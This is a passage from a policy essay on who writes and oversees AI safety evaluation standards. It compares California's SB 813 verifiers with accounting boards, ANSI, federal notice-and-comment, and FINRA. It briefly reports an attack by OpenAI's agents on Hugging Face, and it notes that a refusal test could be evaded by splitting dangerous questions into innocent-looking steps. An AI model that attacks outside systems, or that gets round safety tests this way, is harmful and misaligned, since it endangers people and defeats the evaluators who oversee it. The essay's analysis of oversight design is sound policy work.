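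These counts assume that everybody attends. The text did not provide for salaries or expenses. A large company can lend the commission an employee, but a consumer group with a handful of staff loses much of its capacity when one of them spends days reading drafts. Suppose four members support the harder test, including the civil-society and workers' members, and each of those two misses one meeting in four while everybody else always attends. Both are present 56 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75). At the other meetings the proposal ties or loses, so its supporters win only slightly more than half the time despite holding a majority of the seats.

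### Civil society on standards committees

Büthe and Mattli found that non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented even in open standards bodies. Open membership lets these groups join but does not cover the cost of their time. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined civil society's part in the standards for the EU's AI Act and reported similar obstacles, including the time, money and technical knowledge required. It recommended more support for groups that want to take part.

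Funding helps groups attend standards meetings but does not give them a vote. The EU, for example, pays a few organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests to take part in standards work, but national standards bodies vote on the finished texts.

Counting civil-society members is easier than showing that they change a standard. A member may win a concession during drafting that never appears in a vote, or vote against every draft and change nothing. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) offers some evidence that seats matter when they carry enough votes, because its American rules tightened faster than those of its industry rival. But FSC's environmental founders also campaigned for it, so the difference can't be attributed to its voting rules alone.

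Judging a biological-weapons test would be much harder for a consumer advocate on an AI verifier's board than judging a logging rule is for an environmentalist in the Forest Stewardship Council. Without their own technical staff, the advocate would have to rely on the verifier's or a developer's account of the test. Paying for an adviser might help the advocate more than a second board seat would.

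The public also has no right to remove the civil-society member from the board. A Californian who thought that member had accepted too much risk could only complain to the Speaker. People in other states or countries could not even do that, although the same model might be sold there.

### Accounting's standard-setters

Accounting boards are the usual model for an independent private writer of standards, and the profession has tried several kinds. After the 1929 crash, Congress required companies that sold stock to the public to report their finances truthfully and in a standard form, but left the details largely to accountants. For years, committees whose members kept their jobs at accounting firms wrote the American rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced them in 1973. Its members work full time and cut ties with their former employers, and the trustees of a separate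 foundation appoint them.

In 1973 the profession also created the International Accounting Standards Committee, which had the older design. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work* (Gadinis, 2026), a Fortune article by a Berkeley law professor, describes the committee as "a club" for its first quarter century. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board, the IASB, replaced it. The new board's members worked full-time, gave up their links with their firms, and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

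A further change in 2009 gave public officials a formal role. According to Gadinis, a monitoring board of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who sits on the standard-setting board "and nothing else". The monitoring board exercises this veto indirectly, by approving the foundation's trustees, who choose the standard-setters. A voter who disliked an accounting rule would have to work through a government, then a regulator, then the trustees, who might eventually appoint someone else.

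According to NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, the US SEC may recognise a private body's accounting standards as "generally accepted" only if the body meets certain criteria, such as keeping its standards up to date and being able to improve financial reporting and protect investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set these criteria, also requires that most of the body's trustees have no current or recent job at an accounting firm, that its standard-setters decide by majority vote, and that its funding come from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so a company that dislikes a rule cannot stop paying.

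FASB's voting threshold has been debated too. In 1990 its trustees raised the number of votes needed for a new standard from four of seven to five, and in 2002 they lowered it back to four.

### Complaints about the accounting boards

Tax Research UK's *Accounting rules 'far too important to leave to accountants'* (2009) quotes a Financial Times report in which Henri de Castries, then chief executive of the insurer Axa, called the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) "accountable to no one". De Castries thought Europe should not have given the board control of the rules, because setting them was "an instrument of political sovereignty". The blog agreed for a different reason, alleging that the four largest accounting firms "basically controlled" the board.

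The two complaints need separate answers. De Castries ran a company that had to follow the rules, so industry can make the accountability complaint as readily as consumers can. The blog's allegation is too strong, because the board's members had left their firms. But the large firms were among the foundation's main donors, and many standard-setters had spent their careers in or around those firms and were likely to keep habits of mind they had acquired there.

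In the best-known US case of industry influence, companies worked through elected politicians. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies count the stock options they gave executives as an expense, which would have lowered their reported profits. Companies lobbied hard against the plan, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution opposing it. FASB settled for asking companies to disclose the cost in a note to their accounts. It made the expense compulsory only in 2004, after the Enron scandal had changed the politics. In October 2008, political pressure in Europe led the IASB to relax a rule on banks' assets within days, without its usual consultation.

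More political control may not protect a standard from industry. In this case, the independent board had proposed the stricter rule, and elected senators helped companies stop it. The senators were entitled to object on accountability grounds, since the choice affected investors, employees and executives differently, but their intervention also gave industry the influence over the standard that the capture charge is about.

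### Gadinis's case for an AI standards board

Gadinis wants AI oversight to copy the accounting design. The argument starts with *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 Supreme Court decision that, on Gadinis's account, made every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answer to the White House. Any new AI regulator would therefore be run by officials the President could dismiss at will. Gadinis thinks frontier developers want rules but fear such a regulator.

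Developers have already built much of what a regulator would ask for. They publish safety frameworks and system cards, which list what a model can do and where it fails. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and outside organisations test some models before release. Gadinis argues that the EU's AI Act largely copied the firms' own arrangements. But developers cannot independently check that they followed their own procedures, and Gadinis cites the failure of OpenAI's nonprofit board to restrain its chief executive as proof that a company's structure is not enough. There is still no written standard, and there are no auditors to apply one.

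An older paper, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), makes a similar proposal. It also draws on accounting, along with aviation and nuclear energy, and calls for a permanent board to keep auditing methods up to date as AI changes.

Gadinis's design addresses the capture objection better than most. Full-time board members with no stake in any developer would have less reason to be lenient, and auditors would not control the standards because a separate body would write them. But three features of accounting may not carry over to AI safety.

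Accounting reformers had leverage through the SEC, which could make the international committee's rules much less useful to companies by withholding recognition. No regulator of frontier AI has yet had comparable leverage, so developers could create a board, maintain close ties with its members, and still call it independent.

The President would still have some influence over an AI board. If every agency but the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so does the SEC, and so would a federal agency that recognised the AI board's standards. The President's influence would be limited to accepting or refusing the board, which is a real gain for independence. The IASB's monitoring board dilutes such influence further by dividing it among regulators from several countries, but an AI board recognised only by the United States would lack that protection.

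Gadinis worries about control by an elected President, while critics who call the boards unaccountable worry about the lack of it. Both worries are reasonable, because a President might relax a standard for a favoured company, and a private board might accept a risk that most voters would refuse. If Congress decided how much risk to allow, both worries would ease, and the board's job would stay close to that of an accounting board, which decides how companies report their losses but not how much they may lose.

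If an independent board began with the developers' existing frameworks, as Gadinis's account of the AI Act suggests it might, its first draft would reproduce industry practice, including the weak points.

### What a board loses without industry

Business groups make the opposite complaint, that a board without industry members will write bad standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-member commission, with two seats for business, could not master every use of AI. The complaint is stronger for frontier models, because a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. An outsider may not know which safeguards slow a model down, or which tests a new training method has made useless.

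*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* treats the choice of developer as a trade-off. Companies that assess their own models have a conflict of interest, but outsiders may lack the skill and information to develop a good test. The paper therefore uses nine criteria to match evaluations with four kinds of developer: government, government working with contractors, independent groups funded by grants, and the AI companies themselves.

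Accounting's standard setters, FASB and the IASB, handle the problem by recruiting members who know the industry and requiring them to leave their employers. An AI board could do the same, but it would cost more. Barnes writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has to compete with frontier developers for staff, because judging their safety arguments requires people who follow the latest research. A board would recruit from the same small group. It might also have to ask new members to give up shares in a former employer, which can be a much larger sacrifice than an accountant makes on leaving a firm.

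Industry can also contribute without voting. Developers could draft tests, answer questions and explain what a proposal would cost, while independent members made the decision and published the advice they had rejected. Outsiders could then see where the board disagreed with developers. Developers would still have influence, since a board that depends on them for facts will tend to see the problem as they do.

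### Who pays the evaluators now

Any AI standards board would draw many of its members, drafters and auditors from the small pool of existing evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to their funders. Developers ran 68 per cent themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from the developers they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropies, companies and governments supplied most of the money, and the concentration was greater than chance would explain. The figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the full network could look different.

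Some of the payments are ordinary contracts. The research group Epoch AI lists its paid work in *Support Us*, including developing a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI and evaluating models for Google DeepMind. Its clients also include the EU's AI Office and METR, so one evaluator can be another's customer. Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Such a list does not remove a conflict of interest, but it lets readers take it into account. The signed version of SB 813 does not explicitly require IVOs to publish anything similar.

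METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that it had taken no payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. But Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that when METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company gave METR about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. METR ran the inquiry using a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

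Free credits give a company less influence over an evaluator than a fee would, because METR cannot spend them on salaries. But the inquiry might have been smaller without them, and the company under investigation chose whether to provide them. Access to unreleased models gives companies similar influence. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a story first published by CalMatters, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on registering auditors, said evaluators had spoken of having to be careful, "because we want them to let us back in". This account is secondhand and isn't about any particular evaluator, but an evaluator would have this incentive even if a charity paid all its bills.

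Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that charitable money makes evaluators independent. Bak-Coleman looked into the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside AI companies. Many of the twelve grew out of the effective altruism movement, whose donors fund much of the work on extreme risks from AI, though a few, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, did not. Some of those donors had also invested in AI companies, and staff moved between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had been a policy adviser at OpenAI and then ran the AI programme of a charitable funder.

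Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine BP and Shell as the companies and a charity financed by their investors as the funder. The analogy is a fair test of how the arrangement looks, but it does not show that any evaluation was too lenient. Bak-Coleman says the argument is about the structure, not anyone's intentions.

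Donors who give money because they fear a catastrophe have little reason to want tests for one made easier, but they may affect which dangers get tested. If most of a board's experts came from organisations founded to study extreme risks, the board might write demanding tests for biological weapons and few for discrimination in hiring. A consumer advocate or a union could object to that, which is a good reason to give them seats, although a seat would not help them judge the biology.

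Evaluators also have an interest in laws that require evaluations, because those laws create customers for them. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, expects opponents to use these links against anyone who recommends such laws. Leicht suggests that evaluation companies become more openly commercial and leave the policy argument to governments and civil-society groups with no stake in the business. That would make the companies' motives clearer but also increase their dependence on paying clients.

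The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from participating companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers could then no longer shop for a lenient auditor, as forest companies do when they pay more for certifiers that report fewer violations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic similarly wants government money or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of "any given developer".

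An evaluator with pooled funding doesn't depend on any one company, but it still depends on the companies as a group. The clearinghouse's fee would be opt-in, so if its auditors became too strict, the few frontier developers could all stop paying at about the same time. Congress solved this problem for FASB by making the fee compulsory. It could do the same for AI and set aside part of the money for the consumer and labour members who would otherwise miss the meetings.

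## Whether public comment can check a privately drafted technical standard

A consumer group without a seat on a standards board can still comment on its drafts. How much the comment achieves depends on whether the board has to respond and whether anyone can overrule its response.

A hypothetical draft standard tests whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Testers ask the model 200 direct questions, and it passes if it refuses at least 190. A biologist submits a comment with two objections. The first is technical, that a model could refuse every direct question but answer the same questions once a user splits them into innocent-looking steps. The second is about how much danger to accept, since the biologist thinks a model that answers ten of the direct questions should fail.

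### Notice and comment in a federal agency

If a US federal agency were writing the test as a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would govern how it handled the letter. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee 2019) reviews the procedure. The agency publishes a draft with its legal authority, reasoning and evidence, and the draft must give fair notice of the changes the agency is considering. Anyone may then comment in writing. After considering the comments, the agency publishes a final rule, which binds people much as a statute does.

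The duty to answer comments came mostly from judges. Levin's essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum describes how courts and agencies have built on the Act's "relatively skeletal text" over eight decades. From the 1970s, courts required agencies to explain their final rules fully, and became more likely to overturn a rule if the agency had not responded meaningfully to public comments. A court reviewing a rule asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily, given the evidence it had at the time.

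An agency would have to respond to the biologist's technical objection by changing the test or explaining why the original was good enough, and a court could strike down the rule if it did neither. The agency could more easily dismiss the objection to the pass mark by replying that it had considered a stricter mark and judged the cost too high, because courts usually defer to a reasoned answer of that kind. As Yackee puts it, the law gives the public a right to participate in rule-making but not to influence it.

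Agencies can sometimes skip public comment. The Administrative Procedure Act does not require it for voluntary guidance, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that an agency may issue a binding rule without it for good cause, such as an emergency. GAO found in 2012 that agencies that did this often asked for comments afterwards. An agency that had to replace a broken AI test within days might well use this exception.

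### The same letter at a private standards body

Many American standards bodies follow the Essential Requirements of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit that accredits organisations to write national standards. Committees must be open to anyone the standard directly affects, must not let one interest dominate, and must reach consensus, which requires more than a simple majority but not unanimity. A committee announces its draft in ANSI's bulletin and takes comments for 30 to 60 days, depending on how easily people can get the text. It must try to resolve each objection, reply in writing with reasons, and explain how to appeal. Voting members see any unresolved objection and may change their votes.

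On paper, this procedure gives the biologist nearly as much as an agency's would, but different people make the decision. For safety standards, ANSI usually considers a committee balanced if no interest group holds more than a third of the seats. Suppose a committee has four developers, four companies that use AI, and four academics and consumer advocates, and needs two thirds of the votes to approve a test. The developers and the companies that use AI can approve the original test by eight votes to four, even if every other member agrees with the biologist.

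The biologist could appeal within the organisation and then to ANSI. But ANSI reviews whether the committee followed its procedures, not the technical merits. Courts rarely go further, because the Administrative Procedure Act binds government agencies, not private committees.

The main exception is antitrust law. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, which writes the American electrical code, was about to approve plastic conduit for wiring in more buildings. Because the association was open to new members, steel conduit makers were able to recruit 230 people to join and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where members rejected it by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against the leading steel conduit maker in 1988. The plastic conduit maker could sue because it had lost sales, but a member of the public who objects to a lax AI test would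 struggle to bring such a case.

Neither Ball's proposal nor the signed version of SB 813 requires private verifiers that write their own AI standards to follow ANSI's procedure.

### When government adopts a private text

A 1995 law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless that would be impractical or conflict with other law. Circular A-119, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how to apply the law and defines a consensus body by openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus, much as ANSI does. A verifier whose staff drafted a standard in private would not qualify as a consensus body, although the circular still allows agencies to use other kinds of standards.

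Agencies usually make a private standard binding by citing it in a rule instead of reprinting it, which is called incorporation by reference. The agency still has to publish its proposal and answer comments, so an outside expert, such as a biologist, gets another chance to comment. By then, the committee that drafted the standard has made its choices. The agency can add exceptions, but if it rewrote much of the text, it would lose the benefit of having someone else draft it.

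Commenters may also have to pay to read the standard. Federal law counts an incorporated standard as published if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects, and agencies have treated a standard on sale as available. If an agency proposed to adopt the ISO standards on AI that Hadfield and Clark bought, a consumer group might have to spend about $2,500 to read them before commenting. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that a non-profit could post standards for free once governments had incorporated them into law, but the ruling does not clearly cover standards that an agency has only proposed to adopt.

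An agency can incorporate only the edition of a private standard that it names, so it needs a new rule to adopt later revisions. This stops the private committee from changing the law without public comment, but it can leave the law citing an old edition, which would be a serious drawback for AI tests that go out of date within weeks.

Under a 2008 federal law on cribs and other infant products, when a private body revises a standard that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has adopted, the new version becomes the federal standard after 180 days unless the commission finds within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. A similar law for AI would let tests keep up with the technology and give a public agency a veto, but it would not guarantee the public a chance to comment on each revision.

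### Who comments and who changes rules

Early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence over final rules. Yackee and Yackee (2006) then analysed over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not, and that business influence grew as its share of the comments rose. The sample is small, but later work on other stages and agencies points the same way:

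- Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through OMB review, which happens before publication. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but this was not true when only public interest groups did.
- *Comments That Count* (2026) examines letters from listed companies about corporate governance rules at the SEC. The SEC was more likely to cite these letters in its final rules and to make material changes that the companies wanted, especially changes that favoured managers.

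Companies can also influence a rule before there is a draft to comment on. Yackee describes a study of 36 rules at the Department of Transportation in which early participants helped shape what the department proposed and block rules they did not want. When an agency proposes a private standard, a committee has already drafted it, so the committee's members have had this early influence.

The review also describes a study of 40 rules in which agencies responded less to interest groups when Congress had given them clear instructions. This suggests that if a legislature set the acceptable chance of a catastrophe, both agencies and private committees would have less to bargain over.

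Agencies use some of what commenters send them. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to trace 42.3 million comments through the rules of 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026. The final text adopted the commenter's wording about 11 per cent of the time when a comment concerned a provision that the agency later modified, and 26 per cent of the time when it concerned one that the agency added. But these percentages leave out provisions that did not change. Where the researchers could compare a proposal with the final rule, agencies had kept about 49 per cent of the proposed provisions, dropped 43 per cent and modified only 8 per cent. Some of the matching wording may also come from changes that the agency already intended to make.

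An agency can respond to public comments without changing its rule. Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and rejected them, and Love argues that they did this partly to build a record that would hold up in court.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, matched 70,075 comments to individual obligations in 36 rule-makings at the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5 per cent of the others. Within a single rule-making, however, the difference was too uncertain to attribute to the comments, and most revisions concerned obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Fan and Yao conclude that the unfairness lies less in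 how the agency treats a comment than in who has the resources to identify which obligations are worth contesting. They had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation or an individual had sent it, so their comparison of the two groups is tentative.

This conclusion applies well to AI testing. The biologist could object only because the draft showed that testers would ask direct questions. Someone who had never tried to trick a model might read the same paragraph and see nothing wrong.

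### Mass comment campaigns

Sending many letters does not make up for a lack of expertise. Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* shows that advocacy groups concentrate their campaigns on a small share of policies. The commenters they mobilised mostly supported draft policies under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* finds that lobbying coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them. But legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, whereas public interest coalitions ran most of the mass campaigns.

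Public comments can also be faked in large numbers. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, including about 8.5 million generated by a campaign that broadband companies funded.

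A private verifier would show very little by announcing that it had received 50,000 comments. Outsiders would learn more if it published the ten best objections with its answers.

### Comment rounds on AI

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments responding to 40 federal requests for views on AI policy. They removed 10,452 short comments, about four fifths of them from individuals. After further exclusions, 2,664 remained, including 709 from businesses, the largest group.

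The researchers expected that industry might overwhelm officials with technical material, but found little sign of it. Comments from universities, civil-society groups, governments and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of equal length. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses did.

These figures show which commenters documented their claims, but not which ones persuaded officials. A developer can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and an agency may have no other source for that information. Tran and colleagues also note that AI companies have far more access than other commenters to lobbying, the media and congressional hearings. Their finding weakens the idea that industry captures regulators through comments alone, but it does not show that regulators resisted industry influence.

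Most AI comment rounds in recent years have concerned plans or guidance, not binding rules. In 2025 the White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan, but it had asked for them before writing anything, so there was no draft to compare with the final text.

Readers can compare drafts that NIST, the federal standards institute, published before and after public comment. In July 2024 it published a draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on how developers should manage the risk that people will misuse powerful models. After taking comments, it published a second draft in January 2025. The second draft had more detailed guidance on evaluating models, appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and more advice for open models, which anyone can download. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk.

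Most of these changes drew on knowledge that public comment is good at collecting. The emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to some baseline, is different because it affects how much danger counts. The guidance is voluntary, so NIST did not have to give a reasoned answer to each significant comment, and a reader of the two drafts cannot tell whose arguments persuaded it. An auditor who later used the guidance as a benchmark would apply NIST's judgement about marginal risk to developers without having to reconsider it.

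NIST has since asked for comments on other AI documents, including a January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests for language models. In 2025 it also began a pilot project on "zero drafts", preliminary texts that anyone can contribute to and that NIST then hands to a private standards body to develop. This lets outsiders contribute early, when companies have had the most influence, though the private committee can still rewrite the text.

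AI may also affect how officials read comments. Spangher and colleagues report that at least seven federal agencies use AI tools to help analyse them. The researchers had language models write comments on 558 sets of proposed rules and compared these with comments written by people. Most of the models agreed least with labour unions, and one opposed proposals in 5 per cent of its claims, compared with 30 per cent for people. The study did not test how models summarise comments, but an agency that used a developer's model to summarise objections to rules for that developer should have someone check what the summary left out.

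### What comment can do about each charge

Public comment does more to answer the objection that developers can capture verifiers than the objection that verifiers are unaccountable, because it makes a lenient test harder to hide. If a verifier must publish its draft and answer a biologist's comments in writing, rival verifiers, journalists and customers can judge the answer. This works only if enough capable outsiders read the drafts and someone with power over the verifier acts on what they find. Otherwise, the evidence on business influence suggests that public comment could make capture worse by giving developers another way to press for changes.

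Public comment only partly answers the objection that private verifiers are unaccountable, because it gives people reasons for a standard but no control over the verifier that wrote it. A biologist who thinks the pass mark is too low may receive a careful, honest reply and still have no way to remove the board that set it. At a government agency, comment adds to the control that elected officials and courts already have, but a private verifier may not be subject to any such control. In Scharpf and Schmidt's terms, comment improves throughput legitimacy, the fairness and openness of the process, but provides little input legitimacy unless a public body makes the final decision.

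### The gap in California's law

The Chamber of Commerce asked whether standards from SB 813's proposed commission would go through notice and comment, and warned that "quasi-regulatory standards" might otherwise develop without the usual safeguards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that McNerney tie the commission's final adoption of standards to the state's notice-and-comment procedure, but the amended text the committee printed did not mention that procedure.

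California has its own Administrative Procedure Act, which is in some respects stricter than the federal one. According to the California Office of Administrative Law's *California Law and the Administrative Procedure Act* (2023), a regulation includes any "standard of general application" that a state agency adopts to implement, interpret or make specific the law it administers, whatever the agency calls it. Unless a statute expressly exempts the regulation, the agency must give notice, take comments and explain why it rejected alternatives. The Office of Administrative Law then checks that the regulation is clear, necessary and within the agency's authority. A regulation adopted without this procedure is an "underground regulation" and has no legal effect.

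The commission would have been a state body, and its standards would have applied to any AI system of a given type. Public.Law's *Water Code section 10729.2* shows that legislators have exempted the state's technical guidance on groundwater, but the July text of SB 813 contained no similar exemption. The answer to the Chamber's question was therefore probably yes, at least for the standards that spelled out what state law required. When legislators removed the commission in August, they also removed the standards to which public comment would most clearly have applied.

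Under the signed law, the answer depends on which document is at issue:

| Document | Who writes it | Does California's procedure act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for choosing IVOs | The Government Operations Agency | Probably yes |
| "Identified" standards | Unclear | Uncertain |
| The tests and pass marks an IVO uses | The IVO | No |

The criteria for choosing IVOs look like regulations because they will apply to any auditor that seeks designation and will fill in what the statute leaves open. The January text, according to CalMatters, expressly let the commission "adopt regulations", while the signed law does not expressly give the agency that power. But the procedure act covers rule-making power under any statute, and courts resolve doubts in favour of applying the act. An instruction to "develop criteria" very likely confers rule-making power.

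The Business Software Alliance complained that the bill did not specify whether standards would be identified through "a formal administrative process". If the agency publishes a list of standards, and an audit that follows one of them becomes relevant in court, there is a good argument that the list is a regulation. An injured person's lawyer could then argue that the list had no legal effect because it was drawn up without notice and comment, so the developer's audit had not followed an identified standard. The developer could reply that the list does not require anyone to do anything. If a working group identified the standards, a court would first have to decide whether the agency had adopted them at all.

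The Alliance would prefer California to rely on international bodies such as ISO, which has published more than 20 AI standards through its joint committee with the IEC. If the agency identified those standards, Californians could object to their inclusion, but the state could not change their text. People might also have to buy the standards to read them.

The procedure act binds only state agencies, so it doesn't cover an IVO's own tests. When the agency accepts an applicant's methods, it is probably not making a rule of general application, because the decision concerns one organisation. An IVO could therefore adopt the 200-question test without showing it to anyone outside, ignore the biologist's letter, and lower the pass mark from 190 to 180 a month later. The Legislature might learn of the change from the IVO's next annual summary, if the summary were that detailed.

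The agency could close much of this gap through its criteria. The law requires it to consider whether an IVO can identify suitable metrics and methods, and it could ask applicants to publish draft tests, answer comments and report unresolved objections to the state, though the law does not require this. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to settle the criteria, and if the procedure act applies, it will have to publish them in draft and respond to public comments. A consumer group that wants a say in IVOs' tests should therefore comment on the criteria, before any IVO starts writing tests.

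## Government approval of private rules in finance and electricity

In American finance and electricity, private bodies write binding rules, but a federal agency must approve them first. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers, is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces the industry's rules under a government agency's supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards meant to keep the power grid from failing, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

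Companies must obey these rules, which gives the rules far more public force than a California IVO's tests. People who want a FINRA for AI expect federal approval to make up for the rules being privately written. How well it does that depends on what officials can do with a draft and how closely they review it.

### A FINRA rule from draft to force

Brokers lend some customers money to trade with, through margin accounts. Until 2026, FINRA's rules required "pattern day traders", customers who bought and sold the same security within a day at least four times in five business days, to keep at least $25,000 in the account. The minimum restrained people who might lose borrowed money quickly, but it also limited this kind of trading to fairly wealthy customers.

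FINRA says its staff draft a proposal, estimate its economic effects and take it to committees of small and large firms before the board votes. The board may then ask the public for comments or send the proposal straight to the SEC. In September 2025, the board approved a replacement for the day-trading rule (FINRA, 2025). The new rule would drop the $25,000 minimum and the counting of trades, and brokers would instead check that each customer had enough in the account to cover the positions held during the day.

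The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2026), the order that approved the change, supplies most of the later dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17–18 September 2025 | FINRA's board approves the proposal |
| 29 December 2025 | FINRA files it with the SEC |
| 14 January 2026 | The SEC publishes it for comment |
| 4 February 2026 | The comment period closes |
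| 18 March 2026 | FINRA answers the comments |
| 2 April 2026 | FINRA amends the timetable for brokers to comply |
| 14 April 2026 | The SEC approves the amended rule |
| 4 June 2026 | The rule takes effect, with a transition period until October 2027 |

The SEC took 106 days from filing to approval, and the whole journey from the board's vote took about eight and a half months.

Most of the letters supported the change, and many came from individual investors who thought the $25,000 minimum unfair. The order discusses the arguments of only one opponent, NASAA, the association of state securities regulators. NASAA argued that FINRA had not justified scrapping the old rule instead of adjusting it, that free trading apps and social media promoters were tempting inexperienced people to speculate, and that brokers would get too much discretion. It also complained that FINRA had not sought comment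 on the text before filing it.

SEC staff answered each point, mostly by agreeing with FINRA. On the last point, they wrote that FINRA has no duty to consult before filing, because the SEC takes comments itself. They also supported the new rule for a reason of their own, because every broker must calculate a customer's shortfall from the same underlying margin requirements, which reduces the risk that brokers will compete by demanding less from customers. The answers are reasoned and a court could review them, but much of the evidence came from FINRA, including its outreach to firms and its economic assessment.

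The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets issued the order under delegated authority, so the commissioners did not vote on it. The staff also invited comments on the April amendment until 8 May, more than three weeks after approving it. This did little harm because the amendment changed only the timetable, but a comment period that follows a decision gives the public little or no say in it.

The SEC had to decide whether the rule was consistent with the Securities Exchange Act, which requires FINRA's rules to protect investors and the public interest, among other aims. It did not have to find that the rule was the best one possible. Whether people with small savings should be free to day-trade on borrowed money is partly a question of values, and FINRA's board had answered it before any public official considered the proposed rule.

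### What the SEC can do besides approve

The SEC can disapprove a proposed rule, or open formal proceedings and ask for more argument. The law generally gives it 240 days from publication to decide. If it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved.

Some filings, including those that set fees, take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. FINRA (2026) lists two filings that took effect on 28 April to recover the cost of a market-wide database of trades.

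The SEC can also add to or delete from an SRO's rules after public notice, though it has rarely done so. In 1988 it tried to add a rule to the exchanges' listing standards to protect shareholders' voting rights, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1990 because Congress had not given the SEC power over that subject. Still, the power to rewrite rules gives SEC staff a strong position when they ask FINRA to change a draft, which they can do before the draft becomes public.

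### Congress widens the SEC's control in 1975

The SEC once had less control. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges to govern themselves. The Cato Institute quotes William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, as saying that the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door", loaded and well oiled, and hope never to use it. In 1938 Congress extended the idea to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which led to FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

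For most of its history, the New York Stock Exchange made its brokers charge the public fixed minimum commissions, so customers could not shop for a cheaper broker. The exchange openly enforced this private rule, which benefited its members at the public's expense. The SEC ended the practice in May 1975.

A few weeks later Congress passed the Securities Acts Amendments of 1975, which required SROs to file their rule changes with the SEC and, in most cases, wait for approval. The amendments also gave the SEC wider power to alter SROs' rules and to review how they disciplined members. The Cato Institute calls the result federalisation, meaning that the private body keeps its expertise and does most of the daily work while the agency increasingly determines the rules.

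Government approval of the NASD's rules did not stop its members from influencing how it applied them. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq market, who had avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. Two economists had noticed the pattern in trading data before the association acted. The association, which became part of FINRA in 2007, had to strengthen its enforcement and bring more outsiders onto its boards.

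### A weighted vote at NERC

The grid's reliability standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In 2005 Congress authorized mandatory standards and told FERC to choose a body to write them. FERC chose NERC, which had run the voluntary system, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007.

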